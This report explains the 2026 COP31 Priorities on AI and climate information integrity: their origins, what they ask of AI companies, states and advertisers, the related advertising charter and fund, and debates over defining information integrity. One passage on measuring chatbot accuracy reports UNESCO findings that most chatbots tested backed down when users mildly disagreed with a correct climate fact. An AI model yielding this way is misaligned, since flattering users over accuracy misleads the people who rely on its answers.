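# The COP31 Priorities for Action on AI and Climate Information Integrity

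## The launch at COP31 and the initiative behind it

The Priorities for Action on AI and Climate Information Integrity (the Priorities) are recommendations about artificial intelligence and what the public learns about climate change. The Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change released them on 13 November 2026 in Antalya, Türkiye, during COP31, the UN climate conference. Brazil, the United Nations and UNESCO (the UN's agency for education, science and culture) co-chair the Global Initiative. The UN uses "information integrity" to mean that people can find accurate, reliable information and nobody systematically misleads them.

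The co-chairs built the document around whether people can rely on what AI tells them about the climate and on what they hear about AI's own effect on the climate, such as how much electricity it uses. UN News' *COP31* (2026), the UN's own account of the day, quotes Charlotte Scaddan, who advises the UN's Department of Global Communications on information integrity. She said the issue was "whether people can rely on what they're told by AI and about it", and not simply whether AI is good or bad for the climate. According to IANS's *COP31* (2026), a news agency report, the co-chairs want states, "AI actors", advertisers, researchers, journalists and funders to act.

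These problems are separate, and one could improve while the other got worse. A chatbot might answer every question about sea-level rise correctly while the company that runs it published nothing about its power use. But both problems leave people dependent on the same few companies. Someone who asks a chatbot about the climate cannot easily see why it answered as it did, and someone who wants to know the answer's carbon emissions has to rely on the company's own figures, if it has published any.

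### Language models and climate questions

The AI in the co-chairs' first question is mostly the language model, a computer system that produces text. Developers build one from a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. They run huge amounts of text through it, much of it from the web, and have it repeatedly predict the next word or fragment of a word. Each time, a training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the right continuation a little more probable. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and ratings of its output, and add an interface to make a chatbot that people can talk to. When a user asks how far the sea will rise by 2100, the model generates its reply one fragment at a time, picking each from those to which it assigns a high probability. Many chatbots also search the web first and add the results to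 the text the model works from.

Predicting the next word does not involve checking whether a sentence is true. Later training and web search can supply some of that checking, but a wrong figure in the right style may still be a likely continuation, and it will read as smoothly as the correct one. The co-chairs quoted the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, as saying that "producing fluent text is easier than producing factual text".

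They also say that more and more people turn to AI for climate information, though neither UN News nor IANS gives a figure. Chatbots are appealing because they answer the user's exact question in seconds, usually in the user's own language, and take follow-up questions. The standard scientific assessments, from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), can run past two thousand pages in a single volume. Some people also get AI answers without choosing to, because search engines now place AI-written summaries above the links.

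### Launched at a COP, not adopted by it

COP stands for Conference of the Parties. The Parties are the states, plus the European Union, that have joined the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, and they meet every year. UN Climate Change, the convention's secretariat, counted 198 Parties at the end of 2025. COP30 met in Belém, in the Brazilian Amazon, in November 2025. COP31 ran in Antalya from 9 to 20 November 2026.

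The official business of a COP is to negotiate decisions. Delegates draft them line by line and put square brackets around any passage that some country has not yet accepted. Fabre (2026) explains in *COP31 : les États s'engagent contre la désinformation climatique* that the Parties can keep, change or delete a bracketed passage until the last minute. They have never agreed on a voting rule for matters of substance, so they adopt decisions by consensus, and a few determined objectors can keep a phrase out. The adopted text goes into the record under a number, and negotiators can cite it in later years. Many COPs also produce a "cover decision", which *COP30 decisions*, a summary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, describes as a place for political issues that the other decisions do not properly address.

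Outside the negotiations, governments, companies, charities and UN agencies use the conference and the presence of the press to announce pledges and publish documents that don't need anyone else's consent. Recent COP presidencies have gathered many of these efforts into an "Action Agenda". A review of COP30 from the University of Edinburgh (2026) covers that agenda in its own chapter, separate from the conference's key outcomes.

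The three co-chairs announced the Priorities at COP31. The Parties did not adopt them, and neither news account names any state that has signed them, so they cannot be described as something the world's governments agreed to. Because the co-chairs did not need the Parties' agreement, they could choose their own wording and put "information integrity" in the title. Wrobleski (2026) reports in *Na COP31, a informação também está em disputa* that, during the same fortnight, Parties were fighting over whether the phrase should appear in COP31's own decisions.

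### How the Global Initiative began

Brazil, the UN and UNESCO announced the Global Initiative on 19 November 2024, at the G20 leaders' summit in Rio de Janeiro. Their press release, *Brazil, UN and UNESCO launch Global Initiative for Information Integrity* (United Nations, 2024), said the Initiative targets disinformation campaigns that delay and derail climate action. (Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads to deceive. Without that intent, it is misinformation.) The idea came up in G20 talks, but the founders set up the Initiative as a separate partnership. Chile, Denmark, France, Morocco, Sweden and the United Kingdom joined Brazil at the start. Of those six, only France and the UK belong to the G20.

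The founders based their case partly on the IPCC's 2022 statement that "deliberate undermining of science" was contributing to public misperceptions of the scientific consensus. They also pointed to a gap in research. The Brazilian Presidency's June 2025 concept note, *Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change*, cites a finding that only 6% of the disinformation studies in one comparison dealt with climate change. Research on climate disinformation also focused heavily on English and richer countries, and it tended to examine the content of false claims rather than who paid for them or how technology companies' systems spread them. The Initiative therefore began largely as a way to pay for research, through a fund that UNESCO administers, alongside diplomacy and public campaigns.

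Under the concept note, a steering committee sets the initiative's strategy and decides by consensus. Its three co-chairs are Brazil, UNESCO and the UN's Department of Global Communications, where Scaddan works. Other seats are for the UN climate secretariat, the country holding the G20 presidency, and states that the co-chairs invite based on regional diversity, climate ambition and how much each state pays into the fund. UNESCO hosts the initiative's secretariat. An advisory group checks the methods and results of the research and gives technical advice. The planned invitees included the IPCC, the UN Environment Programme, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and two research networks that study the information environment, the International Panel on the Information Environment and the Observatory on Information and Democracy. WMO (2025) confirmed that it joined the scientific advisers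 when the steering committee first met, in February 2025.

Neither the 2024 press release nor the 2025 concept note mentions AI. The founders had in mind organised denial, greenwashing (making a product or company look better for the environment than it is) and the harassment of climate scientists, much of it on social media. In those cases somebody usually wants to mislead the public. A chatbot can get a climate question wrong without anyone intending to mislead, so the Priorities take the Initiative some way from the problem Brazil and its partners designed it to address.

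### The Belém Declaration and the COP30 decision

COP30 produced two texts on information integrity, and press coverage tends to run them together.

The Global Initiative's *Declaration on Information Integrity on Climate Change*, or Belém Declaration, dates from 12 November 2025. Members of the steering committee drafted it after talks with the advisory group, and any state may sign it, including those outside the Initiative. Environment Africa Magazine's *COP 30* (2025) reported ten initial signatories, including Brazil, Canada, Chile, France and Germany. The copy on the COP30 website lists thirteen, including Austria, Belgium and the Netherlands.

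Signatories commit to promoting accurate climate information in line with human rights law, including freedom of expression, and to supporting a varied and financially viable press. They also promise to work to include information integrity in Action for Climate Empowerment, the part of the UN climate talks that covers education, public awareness, participation and access to information. The rest of the text appeals to business, governments, civil society, universities and funders, and does not mention AI either. In the clause that comes closest, the signatories urge governments to call on technology companies to assess "whether and how platform architecture contributes" to undermining climate information, and to give researchers access to data. The Priorities address much the same request directly to the companies that make AI systems.

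According to EnviroNews Nigeria, the Declaration was an outcome of COP30's Action Agenda. Like the Priorities, it therefore falls outside the formal negotiations, but governments have signed it.

The other text, "Global Mutirão", is a decision that the Parties did adopt. It is named after a Brazilian word for communal work, and C2ES, an American climate policy institute, calls it the key consensus political outcome of COP30. The adopting body was technically the meeting of the Parties to the 2015 Paris Agreement, which takes place at the same conference. The official text is in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2026). Information integrity comes up in the last clause of the preamble, where the Parties welcome the Belém conference as the "COP of Truth" and credit it with, among other things, "promoting information integrity and strengthening multilateralism". In a separate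 paragraph they recognise the COP30 presidency's efforts in launching "voluntary initiatives", but they do not name the Declaration there.

The co-chairs emphasize this clause. It was the first time the phrase had entered a COP outcome decision, and the United Nations said the adopted text also acknowledged, for the first time, the need to tackle climate disinformation. That reading is generous, since the clause does not contain the word "disinformation" and assigns no action to anyone. The clause is valuable because it passed by consensus, so supporters can now answer objections to the term by pointing out that no Party in the room at Belém blocked it.

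### Members, signatories and national plans

Joining the Global Initiative is separate from signing the Declaration, and the two lists of states differ. According to Brazilian government minutes, the Initiative grew from seven member states to fifteen in its first year. Morocco, Peru and the United Kingdom were among the fifteen but not among the Declaration's first thirteen signatories. Austria had signed the Declaration without being a member of the Initiative. International bodies also take part, including the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, according to the United Nations web page *Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change*.

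Australia was the sixteenth to endorse the Declaration. Comms Declare's *Australia joins climate misinformation agreement* (2026), dated 17 August, reports that the government announced the move at a meeting with Pacific climate ministers in Sydney. Fabre, writing on 18 November for QuotaClimat, a French association that campaigns on environmental information, lists Australia among the countries that endorsed it that week in Antalya. The August date must be right, since the Comms Declare article predates the conference by almost three months. The Parliament of Australia's *The Integrity Gap* (2026) shows that a Senate committee had recommended the endorsement in March.

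None of these sixteen members is in Asia or Eastern Europe, and Morocco is the only one in Africa. The Initiative recognises this weakness, and its *Plan to Accelerate the Promotion of Information Integrity on Climate Change*, which it contributed to the Action Agenda, sets a target of 30 member states from all of the UN's regional groups. At least six of them are to have a "national chapter" to carry out the work at home. The Initiative had one such chapter in November 2025.

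The number of signatories to the Declaration is less certain. On 13 November 2026, IANS reported that 29 countries and the European Union had signed. Five days later, Fabre wrote that Colombia had signed and that the Declaration now had 29 signatories. QuotaClimat most likely left out the EU, which is not a country. If it included the EU, its total is one country short of IANS's. The list under the Declaration on the COP30 website doesn't resolve the difference, because it includes only thirteen signatories.

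Even the larger count of 30, which includes the EU, is about 15% of the Parties to the climate convention. The group is also very European. Euronews' *‘Emotional traps’ and fake experts* (2026) reports that fifteen EU member states had signed individually before the EU itself signed on 20 January 2026, so they make up at least half of the 29 other signatories.

QuotaClimat went to Antalya to enlarge that group, one of the aims Torrente (2026) set out before the conference in *COP31 : QuotaClimat se mobilise pour l'intégrité de l'information*. Its tally of successes therefore comes from an interested party, though a well-placed one. Besides Colombia's signature, Fabre lists a national roadmap and €2 million for the UNESCO fund from Germany, and a national plan from France, announced by its climate ambassador, Benoît Faraco. South Africa, which had resisted the term "information integrity"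 as recently as June, is setting up a working group and a national strategy. Fabre also counted at least 28 events on the subject between 9 and 18 November, compared with 13 at COP30.

According to IANS, the signatories "are implementing" the Declaration, but that seems premature for some of them. France and Germany signed in Belém and announced the following November that they would have a plan. Belgium and the Netherlands, also on the list of thirteen, were still considering whether to draw one up.

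## What the Priorities ask, and of whom

The co-chairs want six groups to act. One is "AI actors", a term from the OECD's AI principles for anyone with an active role in building or running an AI system. It includes the company that trained a model and also a bank or newspaper that puts someone else's chatbot on its website. The co-chairs' launch statement is much more specific about some of the six groups than others. IANS and UN News both report requests to AI companies and to states, but neither reports any specifically for researchers or journalists. The statement is a summary, so the full document may well contain more requests for them.

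### What a company would have to measure

The co-chairs want AI companies to assess how their systems affect climate information integrity and to publish the findings. The companies have relevant evidence that nobody else has. Outside researchers can ask a chatbot questions and grade its answers, but they cannot see how many users ask about the climate or what they ask.

Accuracy is the easiest part to measure. Climate scientists write questions with agreed answers, the company puts them to its chatbot, and graders mark the replies. The score depends heavily on the choice of questions. An exam question about the greenhouse effect makes a chatbot look more accurate than it is, since the answer appears thousands of times in its training text. Users are more likely to ask whether a heat pump will work in a Finnish winter, or whether to buy a house near a particular river. The company would also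 need to test the version most people use, which is often a cheaper model than the one in its announcements.

The test would also need a lot of questions. If a chatbot gets 190 out of 200 right, it scores 95%, but the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, too wide to separate it reliably from a rival that scores 93%. The result also holds for only one language. Running the same test in 50 languages means marking 10,000 answers, and the company has to start again whenever it replaces the model, which large developers do every few months.

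Single questions don't show how a chatbot responds when a user argues. *Big Tech "Selling Us Hope While Hiding The Harms From Us"*, a newsletter from the campaign coalition Climate Action Against Disinformation (CAAD), reports that UNESCO researchers found that most of the chatbots they tested backed down when users mildly disagreed with a climate fact. An assessment would therefore have to include longer conversations, with graders checking whether the chatbot sticks to a correct answer. Graders would also have to look for omissions, because a reply can contain only true sentences about the uncertainties in climate models and still leave the reader thinking that scientists doubt the cause of the warming.

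Image and video generators need a different test. The co-chairs warned that AI-generated pictures can spread faster than official warnings during a disaster. The developer of an image generator would therefore have to test how often it produces a realistic fake picture of a flood on request, and whether the label marking the picture as artificial stays on when someone reposts it.

All of this concerns what the systems produce, but the co-chairs asked how the systems *affect* climate information. That is harder to measure because it depends on what people believe afterwards and where they would otherwise have looked. The usual method is an experiment in which the company gives two randomly chosen groups of users different versions of the product and asks both groups the same questions before and after. Technology companies already run experiments of this kind to see which version keeps people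 using the product longer. They could use them to study climate beliefs, though they would need users' consent and would probably be reluctant to publish the results.

This request could require a great deal or very little, depending on how it is read. On the easiest reading, a company could write its own test and publish a high score on its blog. The launch statement does not rule this out, since the co-chairs gave no metric, deadline or auditor. The Priorities create no duty like the one in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess their risks to society at least once a year and to pay an independent auditor to check the work.

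Leaving the metric open lets each company pick its own test. Nobody can then compare the findings, so they don't help a user decide which chatbot to trust on sea-level rise. One argument for leaving it open is that developers can train their models on a public test, which raises scores without improving answers to other questions. But an outside body could avoid this problem by writing the questions and keeping them secret.

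### Disclosing four footprints

The second request to AI companies is to disclose their energy use and their carbon, water and land footprints. It belongs in a document about information because, as the co-chairs put it, people have to accept claims about AI's climate impact without the data to judge them. Companies advertise the emissions that AI will help avoid, and critics share alarming figures for the water used for a single chatbot reply. Proper disclosure would make both kinds of claim easier to check.

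Energy is the most straightforward of the four, since data centres have electricity meters. But a company still has to decide whether to count only the AI chips or also the cooling equipment and idle reserve machines, and whether to separate the electricity used for training a model from that used for answering users.

A company's reported carbon footprint can change tenfold depending on the accounting method. Suppose a company uses one terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity a year on a grid that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Its footprint is 400,000 tonnes based on the grid's emissions. If it buys renewable energy certificates for 90% of that electricity, it can also report 40,000 tonnes under the usual accounting rules. Both figures are legitimate, but a press office will prefer to publish the lower one. Neither includes the emissions from making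 the chips and constructing the buildings.

Water and land raise similar problems of where to stop counting. Cooling towers evaporate water at the data centre, and power stations evaporate water generating its electricity, sometimes in another region. The land footprint might include only the fenced site, or also the solar farm that powers it and the mines that supplied the metals.

The co-chairs also did not specify in the launch statement whether each figure should cover the whole company or a single question. A company-wide total is useful to a grid planner but nearly useless to someone wondering about one question to a chatbot. A figure per question can fall every year while the total keeps rising because people ask more questions. This seems the most damaging omission, because a company could pick whichever figure looks better and truthfully call it disclosure.

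### What states would have to do

The co-chairs urge states to integrate information integrity into their national AI strategies and climate plans, which different ministries usually write. An AI strategy typically covers research funding, computing capacity, skills and the government's own use of AI. A climate plan covers emissions targets and preparations for a warmer climate. The best-known type is the "nationally determined contribution" that each Party to the Paris Agreement submits every five years.

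In an AI strategy, the government could pay to test chatbots in the country's own languages, since developers have little commercial reason to do this well. It could also refuse to buy a chatbot for public services unless the supplier publishes the chatbot's results on climate and weather questions. In the climate plan, it might have the national weather service publish warnings in a format that chatbots can retrieve directly, so that someone who asks about tonight's storm gets the official forecast. It might also decide in advance which agency will respond to a fake video of a burst dam.

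These are examples, and a government could also comply by adding one sentence to each document. Timing is also a difficulty, because the last round of national contributions was due in 2025 and the next is due in 2030. A state may revise its contribution early, but few will do so for information integrity. AI strategies have no common timetable, so quick results are more likely there.

This request goes a little further than the Belém Declaration, whose signatories promised to work for information integrity within the UN talks on education and public awareness. A national plan has a ministry responsible for it and may also have a budget.

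### What is new since the 2024 Global Principles

According to IANS, the Priorities build on the Belém Declaration and the *UN Global Principles for Information Integrity*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the Principles in June 2024 as recommendations for the whole information system, from elections to public health. The five principles are: societal trust and resilience; healthy incentives; public empowerment; independent, free and pluralistic media; and transparency and research. "Healthy incentives" is largely about business models, above all those that earn money from whatever holds people's attention.

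Making demands of AI companies is therefore not new. The United Nations' full document already had a chapter for AI actors, separate from the one for technology companies, and others for advertisers, news media, researchers and civil society, and states. At the launch, according to the United Nations press release, Guterres appealed to governments, technology companies, advertisers and the public relations industry to take responsibility for the spread and monetisation of harmful content. The UN was also concerned about its own staff. In a global staff survey, 80% of respondents said that harmful information endangered them and the communities they serve.

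The Priorities attribute bad climate information to unintended errors as well as deliberate deception. The climate paragraph in the 2024 text focuses on deception. It describes coordinated campaigns, "often driven by commercial interests", that deny or cast doubt on the science to delay action, along with threats against scientists, activists and broadcasters. The Global Initiative had the same focus when it was founded later that year.

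The footprint request looks like the biggest addition. Going by their titles, none of the five principles deals with a company's environmental accounts. The closest is "transparency and research", where transparency concerns information that passes through a company's systems. In 2026 the co-chairs extended it to information about the systems themselves, which added an environmental reporting demand to a document about communication. The extension is sensible, but the Global Initiative's expertise is in media and disinformation, and engineers and accountants will have to define the figures it is asking for.

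The list of addressees has changed too. It now includes funders, who had no chapter in 2024. The first chapter that year addressed technology companies in general, but the launch statement for the Priorities mentions only AI actors among them. Many big technology companies are also AI actors, and probably few social networks still run no AI model of their own. But such a network could reasonably think that the Priorities don't concern it.

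### How a brand's money reaches a disinformation site

The co-chairs' list also includes advertisers, but most of what concerns them is in a companion document, the Charter for Climate Information Integrity in Advertising. It comes from CAAD and the Conscious Advertising Network (CAN), which campaigns for ethical standards in advertising. The Global Initiative supports the Charter but did not write it. UN News dates its launch to Friday 13 November, the same day as the Priorities. Sustainability Online's *New initiative to assess integrity of AI for climate information launched* (2026), published on 12 November, gave the launch date as 14 November. The Charter may have been published on the Friday and presented at an event on the Saturday.

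CAN and CAAD start from the claim that brands pay for climate disinformation without knowing it. This is a natural result of how companies buy advertising online.

A furniture company, for example, might want to reach people who have just moved house. It gives its budget to an agency, which enters the audience, the dates and a maximum price into buying software called a demand-side platform. At this point the company has mostly chosen a type of person, and few, if any, of the websites where its ads will appear.

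A week later, somebody who has just moved opens an article claiming that scientists faked the temperature record. While the page loads, the site's selling software offers the advertising space to one or more exchanges, along with some data about the visitor and the page. Buying platforms bid on behalf of their clients. The auction takes a fraction of a second. The furniture company wins because this visitor is the kind of person it wants to reach, and its advert appears beside the article.

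The payment then passes down the same chain, from the company to the agency to the buying platform. The exchange and the selling software each take a cut, and the site receives what is left, which may be a fraction of a cent. But the site sells the same space again for each new visitor, so it can support itself with money from hundreds of companies that have never heard of it.

The furniture company can sometimes find out afterwards where its adverts appeared, but the report it gets may only group them by category, or list many thousands of web addresses with a tiny sum against each. Sometimes a reseller stands between the site and the exchange, and the record shows the reseller's name instead. Dishonest sites may also misstate their address. The company can block sites it knows to be bad, but a new site costs very little to set up, and even less now that a language model can write the articles.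 Blocking by keyword is worse, because a company that refuses to appear on any page containing the words "climate change" also withdraws its money from the newspapers that report on the subject properly.

The chain is shorter on social networks and video services because the platform usually runs the auction itself. The advert appears between two posts or before a video, and some platforms share the revenue with the person who uploaded the video.

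CAN and CAAD conclude that disinformation, scams and greenwashing earn money "largely out of sight of the brands paying for them", as quoted in The Media Leader's *UN-backed charter seeks to help brands stop funding climate disinformation* (2026). They list platforms, advertising technology companies, data brokers and generative AI companies among those who profit, and advertisers, insurers, investors and consumers among those who lose. Advertisers are perhaps a little more complicit than this suggests. Buying an audience on whatever sites it visits is cheap, partly because nobody has to check those sites.

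Advertising that keeps a false article online can also make AI less accurate, because a chatbot that searches the web can find the article and repeat it to people who never visit the site.

### What the charter's sponsors want

The Media Leader counts six recommended actions in the charter, and IANS describes four demands.

The first demand is for transparency across the advertising supply chain. Advertisers should be able to see where their adverts appear, without intruding on users' privacy. The furniture company would get a usable list of the sites that carried its adverts, ideally with the amount each one received. This is the demand that directly addresses unwitting funding.

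CAN and CAAD also want digital platforms to verify all advertisers. An advert may itself be disinformation, and verification helps show who paid for it. Identity checks make it harder for scammers and front groups with reassuring names to advertise, but they don't stop a well-known company from misleading people under its own name. The third demand, action on greenwashing, addresses that problem. They also want advertising businesses to publicly disclose their relationships with fossil fuel companies, so that a wind power firm, for instance, can find out whether its agency also works for an oil producer.

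Most of this has precedents. Tobitt's *Ad industry leaders want action on climate disinformation* (2021) reported that, during COP26, CAN had gathered more than 250 brands and industry figures behind an appeal for technology platforms to treat climate falsehoods as they had treated falsehoods about Covid-19. Ferreira's *Statement of Commitment on Climate Information Integrity in Digital Advertising* describes a commitment letter that the Brazilian chapter of the Global Initiative presented at COP30 with more than 130 civil society organisations. According to SDG News, the same session also produced a technical note supporting a draft Brazilian decree on greenwashing. Brazil and Armenia then led a year of work on digital advertising at an international body on online information, and the Forum on Information and Democracy's *New Report* lists digital advertising reform among its main recommendations.

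The charter is modest compared with CAAD's own list of policy demands, which calls for an overhaul of the structures and business models behind online communication. The charter would keep the business model and let advertisers see how it works.

### What advertisers and platforms could object

Platforms could reply that they have already acted. In late 2021, Fortune (2021) reported, Google's parent company said it would stop people earning advertising money from content that denies climate change. Google's advertising team explained that advertisers did not want to appear next to such content. This is encouraging for the charter because it suggests that the interests of brands and campaigners coincide on outright denial. But the policy as Fortune described it would not obviously cover misleading sites that stop short of denial, such as one that accepts global warming but falsely blames wind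 farms for every power cut.

Advertisers could say that the charter asks the wrong companies to act. A supporter of a common definition of climate misinformation told Digiday, a trade publication, that a single advertiser can adjust its own list of excluded sites, but each is "just a small drop in the ocean", and only the platforms can make a structural difference. That seems right, and CAN and CAAD evidently agree, since they address platforms as well. But a platform has little reason to change unless its customers complain, and they can't complain about placements they don't know about. This is a good reason to put transparency first.

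The industry has its own rules on greenwashing. A year before the charter, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) published the fifth revision of its framework for environmental claims, which requires claims to be truthful, clear and substantiated. For advertisers who follow the framework, the charter may add little on the wording of adverts. However, the framework governs what an advert claims, and the problem with the furniture company's honest advert was the page it appeared on.

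The free speech objection is more serious, but it applies much more to some demands than others. Drilled, a climate news outlet, reports that Sebastian Munden, who chairs the industry group Ad Net Zero, told a reporter in 2023 that he was "a big fan of free speech". The group has criticised campaigns that press agencies to drop fossil fuel clients. The charter's sponsors ask for disclosure of those clients, which does not stop anyone from speaking. A brand that declines to pay for a website is not censoring it either. The objection is stronger when one company runs much of the market and applies a single definition of disinformation to every site in it. A site that loses its income that way has good reason to want a precise definition and a right of appeal.

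Advertisers' lawyers will probably worry more about competition law. In August 2024 the social network X sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several large brands, alleging that they had illegally agreed to withhold advertising from it. Within days the federation closed the disputed programme, the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, which had written common standards for where adverts should appear. A brand runs little legal risk if it uses better placement data to make its own decisions, but brands that agree on a shared list of sites to avoid may risk a lawsuit, at least in the United States.

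Privacy looks like a weaker objection. A brand can learn which sites carried its adverts, and at what price, without knowing who was reading. Records of individual auctions are more sensitive because they can contain data about the visitor, but whoever holds them can total them by site before sharing them. Intermediaries may object mainly because full transparency would expose their margins. Sarah Wiley of the advertising watchdog Check My Ads said in a comment printed in CAAD's *UN Global Principles for Information Integrity* in 2024 that intermediaries had turned the spread of hate and disinformation "into big business".

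The charter also needs to define "fossil fuel actor". The brands behind CAN's 2021 appeal included British Gas, which sells gas to households, and SSE, which runs gas-fired power stations as well as wind farms. A definition that covers such companies would require agencies to disclose their work for some of the campaign's own supporters, while one limited to oil, gas and coal producers would leave out much of the industry.

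### The Global Fund and its size

The co-chairs clearly ask other countries to follow Germany and pay into UNESCO's Global Fund for Information Integrity on Climate Change. Germany's €2 million (a little over $2.2 million) is for grants to support research, develop communication strategies and run public awareness campaigns.

Brazil, the UN and UNESCO gave the fund those purposes in 2024, before AI was part of the plan. Neither IANS nor UN News reports that Germany or the co-chairs set aside any of the new money for work on AI. A research group that wants to test chatbots can presumably apply, but it would compete with applicants studying organised denial or planning local radio campaigns.

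UNRIC's *COP30*, an article from the UN's information centre for Western Europe, reported that the fund had started with $1 million from Brazil and had received 447 proposals from almost 100 countries. Divided equally, Brazil's money would have given each applicant about $2,200. The fund instead chose a small number of proposals. Nearly two-thirds of the first projects came from developing countries, which begins to correct the research gap that the founders complained about.

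Germany's contribution is more than twice Brazil's, and together they total about $3.2 million. The founders' original goal was $10–15 million within 36 months of the launch in November 2024. Unless other states have contributed substantial sums, the fund had between a fifth and a third of that goal with a year left.

The cost of the accuracy test described earlier shows roughly how far the money would go. If an expert takes ten minutes to mark one chatbot answer and costs $60 an hour, marking 10,000 answers, enough for 200 questions in 50 languages, would cost about $100,000 per chatbot. Testing ten chatbots would cost $1 million. Germany's entire contribution would pay for two such rounds, and by the end of them most of the models would be out of date. Researchers can reduce the cost by having a language model mark the answers while experts check a sample, but that model may make the same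 mistakes as the chatbot. Even then, a fund of this size could only spot-check a company's published assessment, not replace it.

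## What "information integrity" means and why states dispute it

The co-chairs justify every request in the Priorities on the grounds of information integrity, a term the UN has defined in at least two ways. In June 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres published a policy brief on digital platforms that defined it as the "accuracy, consistency and reliability of information". A year later, the UN's Global Principles used the term much more broadly, to mean a pluralistic information space that supports human rights, peaceful societies and a sustainable future. A fact-checker could in principle apply the 2023 definition one statement at a time, whereas applying the 2024 definition means assessing the whole system through which people learn things, including who owns the newspapers and how platforms make money.

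Wrobleski, like the Global Initiative, uses "information integrity" in a sense between these two. In this sense, the term means that nobody systematically misleads the public, and it requires respect for freedom of expression.

Information integrity describes the information available to a society as a whole, while accuracy describes a single statement. Misinformation and disinformation are kinds of content that differ only in the speaker's intent. A country could have very little of either and still have poor information integrity, for instance if its government published no emissions data and its newspapers had no climate reporters. Censorship means that an authority stops people from speaking or reading. A censor who deleted every false claim about the climate would make what remained more accurate, but readers would have less reason to rely on it, because they could no longer find out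 what the censor had removed or whether the official account was wrong.

### Four hard cases

In 2013 the IPCC reported that the Earth's surface had warmed by 0.05°C per decade between 1998 and 2012, less than half the rate since 1951. The IPCC also pointed out that the period began with a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific that raises temperatures worldwide for a year or so, and a trend that starts from such a peak looks flat. The figure was correct, but quoting it without this explanation was misleading, and doing so knowingly was disinformation. According to the UNFCCC's *Research and systematic observation* (2026), a draft from the Antalya talks, forecasters expect the current El Niño to be the strongest on record. A graph that starts in 2026 or 2027 may therefore look reassuring in 2035, and a fact-checker who checks only whether the numbers are correct will not catch the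 problem.

An honest sceptical argument, by contrast, may be wrong without misleading anyone. The IPCC's likely range for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is 2.5 to 4°C. A scientist who argues from satellite data that the answer is 2°C may be mistaken, but is doing science, and the public is worse informed if it cannot read the argument. An economist who accepts all the physics but would rather spend money on flood defences than on cutting emissions disagrees about policy, not fact. The public can be misled, however, when an organisation presents the scientist's estimate in a hundred adverts as the view of the whole field, even if every word is the scientist's own. Judging such a campaign requires knowing who is repeating the claim, how often, and what else the audience sees. That is a reasonable requirement for a researcher, but it makes information integrity awkward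 to write into law, because the same sentence can be harmless in one place and harmful in another.

In June 2023 the UK's Advertising Standards Authority ruled against adverts by the oil companies Shell, Repsol and Petronas. Shell's adverts promoted its cleaner energy products, and the regulator objected mainly that viewers could not tell how small a part of Shell's business those products were. A company might reasonably argue that an advert for one product, such as a charging point, need not mention the others it sells, but this argument is weak when the advert promotes the company's reputation. The regulator did not need a theory of information integrity to reach its decision, because existing advertising rules already covered misleading omissions.

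A chatbot's error is misinformation at most, since the chatbot does not intend to deceive. Giving one user a wrong figure is an ordinary mistake, like those in encyclopaedias, but a chatbot that gives the same wrong figure to everyone who asks misleads people systematically, even though nobody has lied. For the assessments that the co-chairs want, AI companies would therefore have to look for errors that recur across many users and many phrasings of a question, because screenshots of odd answers prove little about information integrity.

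### The argument for acting

The co-chairs' case depends on three claims: that climate policy needs an informed public, that organised actors mislead that public, and that governments and companies can improve matters without policing opinion. Any of these claims could be false even if the other two are true.

The need for an informed public is clearest in an emergency. People who do not believe a flood warning will not leave their homes. Emissions policy depends less on public knowledge than campaigners tend to assume. Andre and colleagues, in a 2024 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, surveyed about 130,000 people in 125 countries and found that 89% wanted their governments to do more about global warming. If so many people already want action, ignorance of the science is unlikely to be the main obstacle, though people who want "more" may still vote against a higher petrol price. Respondents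 also underestimated their compatriots' willingness to contribute, which probably does matter. While 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, they guessed on average that only 43% of their compatriots would. It is not obvious that anybody spread this false belief deliberately, but better information could still correct it. That is an argument for the broad definition of information integrity over one concerned only with lies.

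The main evidence for the claim about organised actors is a systematic review of thousands of peer-reviewed studies from the past decade, which the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) published in June 2025. Its summary for policymakers, *Facts, Fakes, and Climate Science*, concludes that corporations, governments and political parties intentionally spread inaccurate or misleading accounts of human-caused climate change. These accounts spread through broadcasting and conversation as well as online. The summary also finds that the media often misrepresent the scientific consensus, and it describes the result as a loop in which denial and political inaction reinforce each other while public trust declines.

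The intent is well documented in at least some cases. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute, with members from Exxon and Chevron, drafted a communications plan that defined victory as average citizens recognising uncertainties in climate science. Ellison's *Climate Disinformation, Peace and Security* describes a more recent case, in which some 500 Canadian municipalities received a flood of polished, AI-generated emails that cited climate misinformation to argue against net-zero policies. The organisation behind the emails had a name that mimicked that of a credible environmental group, so recipients would have had to look up the sender to notice anything wrong.

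The review has less evidence on how this affects people in most of the world. According to Ellison, it covers 70 studies on the United States and one on Africa. The IPIE was also one of the Global Initiative's intended advisers, so the Initiative should not cite its findings as independent, although this connection does not make them wrong.

### How much misinformation people see

Some researchers think the public debate exaggerates the problem. In a 2020 paper in *Science Advances*, Allen and colleagues combined data on what Americans watched and read on television, computers and phones. Fake news sites made up 0.15% of the average person's daily media consumption, and news of any kind made up about 14%. Budak and colleagues reviewed the wider literature in *Nature* in 2024 and concluded that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average and concentrated among a small fringe,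 many of whom seek it out. They argued that platforms should be accountable for what that fringe sees, and that journalists and politicians should stop describing the average user as a victim of such content.

These studies measure something narrower than the IPIE does. Allen and colleagues worked from a list of websites known for fabricated or deceptive stories, so their 0.15% would not include an oil company's television advert or a minister exaggerating the cost of wind power on the news. According to the IPIE, much of the misleading material about the climate comes from respectable sources like these. The two findings are compatible because few people read outright fabrications about the climate, while more people probably hear slanted claims from companies and politicians.

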